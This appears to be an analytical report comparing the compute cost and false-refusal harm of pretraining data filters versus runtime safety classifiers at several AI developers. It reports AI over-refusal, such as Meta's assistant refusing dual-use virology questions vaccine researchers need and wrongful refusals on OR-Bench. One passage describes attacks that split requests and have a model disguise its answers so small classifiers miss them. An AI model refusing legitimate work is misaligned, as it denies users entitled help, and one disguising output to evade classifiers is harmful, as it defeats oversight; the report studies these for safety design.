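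OpenAI hasn't published how accurate these filters are or how they affected the models' knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that none of the developers who reported filtering for safety had described their methods. Stella Biderman, the head of EleutherAI, told Goldman that companies avoid giving details of pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns. A company's silence about filtering is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't filter.

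Meta says its protections for Muse Spark, released in April 2026, begin with filtering the training data, but it doesn't say how much it removed. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model scores 88.4% on WMDP biology, compared with 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 90.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta judged that Muse Spark probably reached the company's "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons before other safeguards were added.

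A filter as thorough as O'Brien's should have lowered that score much further, unless this kind of knowledge comes back at larger scale. More likely, Meta's filter was narrow, which would fit Wei's experience. Meta didn't publish scores for an unfiltered version, so the filter's effect is unknown.

Meta relies on refusals and monitoring for the rest, and it doesn't disclose all of its measures. Its assistant refused 86.7% of the virology questions that outside biosecurity specialists said should be refused, compared with 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.6% for GPT-5.4. Meta counts this as a success, but the questions cover dual-use laboratory methods that vaccine researchers need. On OR-Bench, a test made of harmless requests that look harmful, Muse Spark wrongly refused 8.0%, about the same as GPT-5.4 and four times the rate of Claude Opus 4.6. Meta says it may offer the restricted abilities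 to researchers through a tiered-access programme.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published one of the few comparisons between a commercial model and an unfiltered version of it. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cybersecurity material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Nobody has independently verified the scores.

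The filtered model failed twice as many tasks as the other version but did better than the model it replaced. Moonshot says the filtered model kept its general coding skills, but the company gave the press no coding scores to support this, so how much harmless coding ability the model lost is unknown. O'Brien called the reduction weak.

The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from mid-training, which follows the main pretraining run, and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. If the main run still included text on cybersecurity, the model may have kept much of the underlying knowledge. Filtering only the later phases costs less because the developer has less text to label and can test different filters without repeating the main run.

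| Developer | Filtering of training data | Checks while the model is in use | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Experiments; use in a released model unconfirmed | Classifiers, monitoring of past traffic, vetted exemptions | Broad filtering would make models less useful to science; classifiers are easier to adapt |
| OpenAI | Weapons-related text, for GPT-4o and gpt-oss | Small classifiers, then Safety Reasoner | Several layers of protection; flexibility sometimes justifies the extra compute and delay |
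| Meta | Reported for Muse Spark, without details | Refusals and monitoring | Several layers of protection |
| Moonshot | Cybersecurity material, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | None it can enforce on published parameters | Avoids extending the most advanced hacking ability through a public model |

For gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the choice depended less on relative cost than on what was possible. Moonshot plans to publish its model's parameters by 4 November 2026, and after that anyone will be able to run the model without Moonshot's checks. Companies that host such models can still add a classifier, and OpenAI's two open classifiers are free to use. The host then has to pay for the compute and handle complaints about wrongful refusals, and it can avoid both by leaving the classifier out.

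## Cost models for growing traffic and larger models

A company that keeps its model on its own machines can use either safeguard. Which one takes less compute depends on how much people use the model and how large it is. Developers publish few of the numbers needed, so any comparison relies partly on assumptions.

### Break-even between a fixed cost and a running one

Let T be the compute that training takes, and I the compute the model uses to answer people over its whole life. A filter that takes a share f of the training compute costs f × T, once. A runtime classifier with an overhead of h costs h × I, which grows with every answer. The two costs are equal when

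I / T = f / h

O'Brien and colleagues' filtering adds 0.83% to training compute, and Anthropic estimates that its newest classifiers add about 1% to the compute used on answers. If both are rounded to 1%, the classifiers will have used as much compute as the filter once the model has used as much compute on answers as it took to train. At the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's 2025 system, this happens when answers have used only about 4% of the training compute. Suppose, for illustration, that in its first year a service uses as much compute on answers as training took, at a steady rate. The newer classifiers would then match the filter's compute after a year, and the older ones after 15 days.

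The break-even point can also be expressed in tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, serving users takes as much compute as training did once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would reach that point after 6 trillion tokens, or about 300 million requests of the average length in Anthropic's 2025 sample. At 23.7% overhead, the classifiers would have used more compute than the filter after about 13 million requests. The real numbers would be higher, because a service can store its results for the earlier parts of a conversation instead of computing them again.

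Labelling may be only a small part of the compute that filtering requires. If a filtered model does worse in subjects the developer wanted to keep, more training can make up the difference. The compute penalty roughly measures how much more is needed. Shilov and colleagues' weak filter had a penalty of 7% on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, although the model did better in general subjects. A developer that also wants an unfiltered version for vetted users might train a second model from scratch, which adds another 100% of training compute. The table gives the break-even point in each case, as a multiple of training compute. The middle overhead, 6.6%, is the converted figure for Anthropic's two-stage cascade.

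| Cost of filtering, as a share of training compute | Break-even at 1% overhead | At 6.6% | At 23.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling only (1%) | 1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Labelling and a 7% penalty (8%) | 8 | 1.2 | 0.34 |
| Labelling and a second training run (101%) | 101 | 15 | 4.3 |

A developer may be able to avoid the second run. Rathi and Radford argue that the developer could train the missing knowledge back into a filtered model fairly efficiently. If this took one pass over the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed, it would add 8.5% to the training compute, and the break-even point at 1% overhead would be 9.5 times the training compute.

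### How companies divide their compute

Stock-market filings and press reports from 2025 and 2026 let us place some companies on this scale, at least in dollars. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as training. The filter's 1% is a share of only the final run, which produces the released model. Most of a company's research and development (R&D) compute goes to experiments, artificial data and models it never releases.

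In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to final training runs at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. They estimated how many operations each released model took to train and converted the total into dollars, assuming that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They then divided the result by the R&D compute spending that each company had disclosed. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate of the same kind put it at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024.

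The table combines these shares with estimates of what the companies spent on inference (answering users). Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Denain and Wu's work, collected the OpenAI inference figure from press reports and the figures for the two Chinese companies from their stock-market documents. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI relies on reporting by The Information and calls its estimates "somewhat speculative". The 2026 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which combines numbers from the filing with the outlet's own estimates. The share of Anthropic's R&D compute used for final runs is assumed to be close to OpenAI's.

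| Company and period | Inference | R&D compute | Final runs' share of R&D | Inference ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | about $5 billion | 9.6% | 3.8 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $38 million | $142 million | 22.6% | 1.2 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $9 million | $183 million | 12.3% | 0.4 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 10% (assumed) | 6.6 |
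| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $2.4 billion | at least $5.9 billion | 10% (assumed) | 4.0 |

If a filter and a classifier had each cost 1%, the classifier would have cost nearly four times as much as the filter at OpenAI, about the same at MiniMax, and less than half as much at Z.ai. A classifier with an overhead of 23.7% would have cost more than the filter at all three, from about 9 times as much at Z.ai to almost 90 times as much at OpenAI. But if filtering had also carried a 7% penalty, a 1% classifier would have been cheaper at every company in the table. The comparison therefore depends more on the compute a filter wastes on harmless subjects than on the compute needed to run it.

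These ratios could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The estimates of final-run spending depend on assumed prices and chip speeds, and the periods don't match exactly. For MiniMax, a video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated training compute, and a text filter would have little effect on it. The ratios also compare the compute used for answers and for training in the same period, although a company trains a model before serving it. If use is growing, the answers a model gives over its lifetime will take more compute, relative to its training, than the table suggests. The final runs also include training done after pretraining, while a pretraining filter's cost is a share of pretraining alone.

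The ratio also depends on whether it is measured in dollars or operations. According to Denain and Wu, each operation costs more when chips answer users than when they train, because the chips run further below their peak speed. A ratio of 3.8 in dollars is therefore probably lower in operations. Dollars are the better unit for a budget if the overhead is also a share of dollars, as Anthropic's price-based 23.7% was.

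The ratio of inference spending to training spending can be much higher for a single model than for its company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference, for both paying and free users, while GPT-5 was its main model. It also concludes that GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, which was one of a group of runs that together cost OpenAI roughly $480 million. If GPT-5's final run cost less than that whole group, inference cost more than eight times as much as the run. A classifier that added 1% to inference spending would then have cost $40 million over that period, and a filter that added 1% to the cost of the final run would have cost less than $5 million. If OpenAI's peak figure of 16% for safety reasoning had applied to GPT-5 throughout, which is unlikely, the checks would have cost $640 million, more than the final run.

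### When training grows faster than traffic

A running cost doesn't always grow faster than a fixed one. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending on serving paying customers rose about 2.3-fold, from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion. Its spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, to at least $5.93 billion. If classifiers added a constant percentage to serving costs, their cost would also have risen 2.3-fold. If spending on final training runs rose as fast as overall spending on training, research and internal use, the cost of a filter would have risen about fivefold.

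In those six months, a 1% overhead would have cost about $24 million and a 23.7% overhead $564 million. Serving free users might have raised either figure by as much as a quarter, since Tom's Hardware puts the cost of free access at no more than $640 million.

Anthropic's spending on answers may have grown slowly because it couldn't get more compute. Anthropic says in the filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the industry's capacity to supply them. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool, so under such a limit, chips used for either classifiers or filtering can't be used to answer paying customers. The shortage therefore makes both safeguards more expensive without clearly favouring one.

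New chips could quickly change the balance between the two costs. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, about $9.8 billion of it in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. If most of the new capacity goes to customers, the cost of running the classifiers will rise with it.

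### Filtering for larger models

Suppose a filtering classifier with n parameters reads each of the D tokens used to train a model with N parameters. At two operations per parameter for reading and six for training, the filter's share of the training compute is

2nD / 6ND = n / 3N

The number of tokens cancels out, so the share depends only on the sizes of the classifier and the model. If the classifier stays the same size while the model grows tenfold, the share falls to a tenth of its previous value.

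The absolute amounts do depend on the number of tokens. Researchers call a training run compute-optimal when it divides a given amount of compute between model size and training text to get the lowest loss. A common rule for this, which Rathi and Radford appear to have used, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is then 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², while the filter's compute is 40nN. With the same filter, a model ten times as large takes a hundred times as much compute to train and ten times as much to filter its training text.

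Rathi and Radford don't say whether the 224 million parameters of their best filter are the size of each of its two language models or of both together. They are probably the size of each, because an earlier version had 61 million parameters per model and the paper lists the upgrades as going from 61 to 113 to 224 million. The table shows the filter's compute for two models with 448 million parameters in total, and its share of training compute for both readings.

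| Guarded model | Training tokens | Training compute | Filter's compute | Share of training | Share if the pair has 224 million in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | 36 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.3% | 4.1% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 0.15% | 0.07% |

The filter also needs training. Rathi and Radford trained its two language models, with 224 million parameters each, on four times the compute-optimal amount of text. That would have taken about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 12% of the training compute of the 1.8-billion-parameter model and more than running the filter would have taken. The same one-off training would be 0.004% of the training compute of a model with 100 billion parameters, so small research models make filtering look like a much larger share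 of training compute than it would be for a large company.

### Runtime classifiers on larger models

A separate runtime classifier behaves the same way. If it has c parameters and reads every token once, its overhead is c / N. In a cascade with an escalation rate of p, the overhead is about p × c / N. A hypothetical classifier with 5 billion parameters would add 10% to a 50-billion-parameter model if it read every token, and 0.55% at Anthropic's escalation rate of 5.5%. For a 500-billion-parameter model, the figures would be 1% and 0.055%.

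The overhead of a linear probe shrinks too, but more slowly. In a standard design, a layer with d activations has about 12 × d² parameters and does about 24 × d² operations. The probe does 2 × d operations, which is 1 / (12d) of the layer's total. This share falls as the model gets wider, from 0.008% at 1,000 activations per layer to 0.0008% at 10,000, and is negligible at both widths.

The two formulas can be combined for systems whose classifiers don't change in size. The filter reads D tokens of training text with n parameters, and the runtime classifier reads the served tokens with c parameters, or effectively p × c in a cascade. If their effective sizes are equal, they use the same compute once the service has processed as many tokens as the model was trained on. The filter pair with 448 million parameters is about 1.6 times the effective size of a 5-billion-parameter classifier that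 reads 5.5% of the traffic, so the two would use the same compute after 1.6 × D served tokens. For a compute-optimal model with 100 billion parameters, that is 3.3 trillion tokens.

The training text for a compute-optimal model grows in proportion to its size, so a model ten times as large has a break-even point at ten times as many tokens. If the larger model attracts no more traffic than a smaller one, its size favors the classifier. Developers often train on more text than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to serve. O'Brien and colleagues used about 80 tokens per parameter, which would put the break-even point at four times as many tokens as for a compute-optimal model of the same size.

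### Where these formulas stop working

Classifiers may have to grow with the model. A filter that is always 1% of the guarded model's size adds 0.33% to training compute, however large the model gets. A filter 10% of the model's size adds 3.3%, and one as large as the model adds a third. The most capable models have no stronger model to label their data. Rathi and Radford leave open how much labelling compute a model of a given size would need.

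A runtime classifier has a similar problem, because an attacker can ask the guarded model to disguise its answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and told Claude Opus 4 to obscure its replies. On a test of graduate-level science, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. These attacks therefore give the attacker a weaker model, but a more capable model might lose less accuracy and might write in disguises that a small classifier can't follow. If so, the classifier would have to become more capable, though not necessarily larger. Anthropic's move to a newer Haiku model, for example, lowered the running cost of its classifier.

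**Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.** A mixture-of-experts model routes each token to a few of its many groups of parameters, so N in the formulas is the number of active parameters. In a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, a 5-billion-parameter classifier that read everything would add 10% to the compute, not the 0.5% calculated from total parameters. The share for the 448-million-parameter filter would be 0.3% instead of 0.015%. Both shares rise 20-fold, so the break-even point doesn't change.

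**Long agent sessions can cancel the savings from a cascade.** Anthropic measured its 5.5% escalation rate over ordinary traffic. If each step of an automated job had an independent 5.5% chance of escalation, the chance of at least one escalation would be 68% in a job of 20 steps and 99.7% in a job of 100. When a step escalates, the second classifier has to read everything that came before it. If it then kept running until the job ended, it would read nearly all the text in long jobs, and the overhead would approach the roughly 12% needed to run it on all traffic. If it saved nothing between escalations, it would have to start again each time. Over 100 steps of equal length, it would read almost three times as much text as the job contains, and the overhead would be about a third.

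Assuming that escalations are independent gives the worst case, because real ones cluster in a few conversations. The month of traffic Anthropic measured probably included some long jobs too. The calculation shows that the 1% estimate depends on the kind of work people do with the model and could rise without any change in the classifier. The compute for filtering doesn't depend on how people use the model.

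### Refusals against weaker answers

Both safeguards also make some harmless requests go badly, and in both cases the number grows in proportion to traffic. At a hypothetical 100 million requests a day, a flag rate of 0.05% means up to 50,000 wrongful blocks. On this measure, the comparison therefore depends on the share of harmless requests each safeguard affects, not on the amount of traffic.

Let s be the share of harmless requests that fall in the subject affected by removal, and q the share of those that get a worse answer. Removal then worsens the answers to a share s × q of all harmless requests. With invented values of 1% for s and 5% for q, the product is 0.05%, the same as the flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their production system. The table shows the product for other values.

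| Share of requests in the subject (s) | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 20% | q at which removal matches a 0.05% flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.02% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.5% |

A general chat service that gets few biology questions could tolerate a filter that spoils up to half of its biology answers. A service for scientists would do worse with the filter than with a classifier if the filter spoiled just one biology answer in 200, assuming the classifier's flag rate stayed at 0.05%. However, the flag rate would probably be higher on a service for scientists.

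Test scores aren't precise enough to show which case applies. MMLU has about 14,000 questions. If one model is right and the other wrong on a quarter of them, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.4 points, eight times the flag rate. To measure a loss equal to the flag rate, 0.05 points, with a standard error half that size, researchers would need about 4 million questions. A filter with no measurable effect on MMLU could therefore still spoil several times as many answers as the classifier blocks. The 1.7-point fall with O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter would be 34 times the flag rate if it were real and applied equally to all requests.

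Larger losses in a narrow area are easier to see. In Diamant and colleagues' tests, unlearning lowered Zephyr's accuracy on safe questions close to the forbidden subject by 51 points, which gives a q of around 50% for those questions. If they made up 0.1% of a service's traffic, unlearning would spoil about 0.05% of all requests, rising to about 1% if they made up 2% of traffic.

The comparison also needs a weight, because a blocked request and a weaker answer don't do equal harm. If one block is as bad as ten slightly weaker answers, a flag rate of 0.05% does as much harm as weakening the answers to 0.5% of requests, and removal looks better in more of the table. But a false answer that nobody notices may be worse than a block. The weight also depends on what happens after a block, since falling back to another strong model may barely inconvenience the user on a short question.

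Runtime classifiers don't always have low flag rates either. At launch, Fable 5's classifier was in effect a removal method with a q of nearly 100% for biology, except that users still got an older model's answer. If people kept asking the same mixture of questions after the August update, about 15% of biology requests still fell back. In that case, a pretraining filter would have served those users better if it made fewer than 15% of biology answers as bad as a fallback answer. Pretraining experiments haven't tested filters on real biology requests, so we don't know whether a filter strong enough to replace Fable 5's classifier would stay below 15%.

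### Why specialists are hard to measure

For a specialist, s is close to 100%, so the harm depends almost entirely on how often the safeguard fails in the specialist's own field. Suppose 80% of a biologist's requests concern biology. If q is 5%, removal would spoil 4% of the biologist's requests. If biology made up 1% of traffic and all of a 0.05% flag rate fell on it, the classifier would block 5% of biology requests, which is also 4% of the biologist's requests. Under these assumptions, the two safeguards are as closely matched for the specialist as for the average user, but the harm to each specialist is 80 times as great.

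The actual flag rate for specialists could be well above or below 5%. Cunningham and colleagues report one rate for all traffic. They don't say how many harmless scientific requests the complete system blocked, or how many more of these requests the probe flagged than the separate classifiers. Some of the people most likely to trigger a classifier have exemptions, so a measurement that leaves out their traffic will understate how often classifiers flag unvetted specialists.

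A developer could measure the flag rate for biology from its existing traffic by sorting requests by subject and having experts read the flagged ones. With 10,000 biology requests and a true flag rate of 5%, the standard error would be about 0.2 percentage points.

Measuring q is much harder. The developer would need a filtered and an unfiltered model of the same size, and experts to compare their answers without knowing which model wrote them. With 10,000 biology requests, and disagreement on a quarter of them, the standard error would be about 0.5 percentage points, small enough to tell a q of 5% from one of 2%. The extra model would be expensive because a large company would have to pay for a second final training run. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 together cost roughly $480 million. A smaller pair of models would cost far less, but they would have less biology knowledge to lose,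 so their q could be lower than that of the model a biologist would use.
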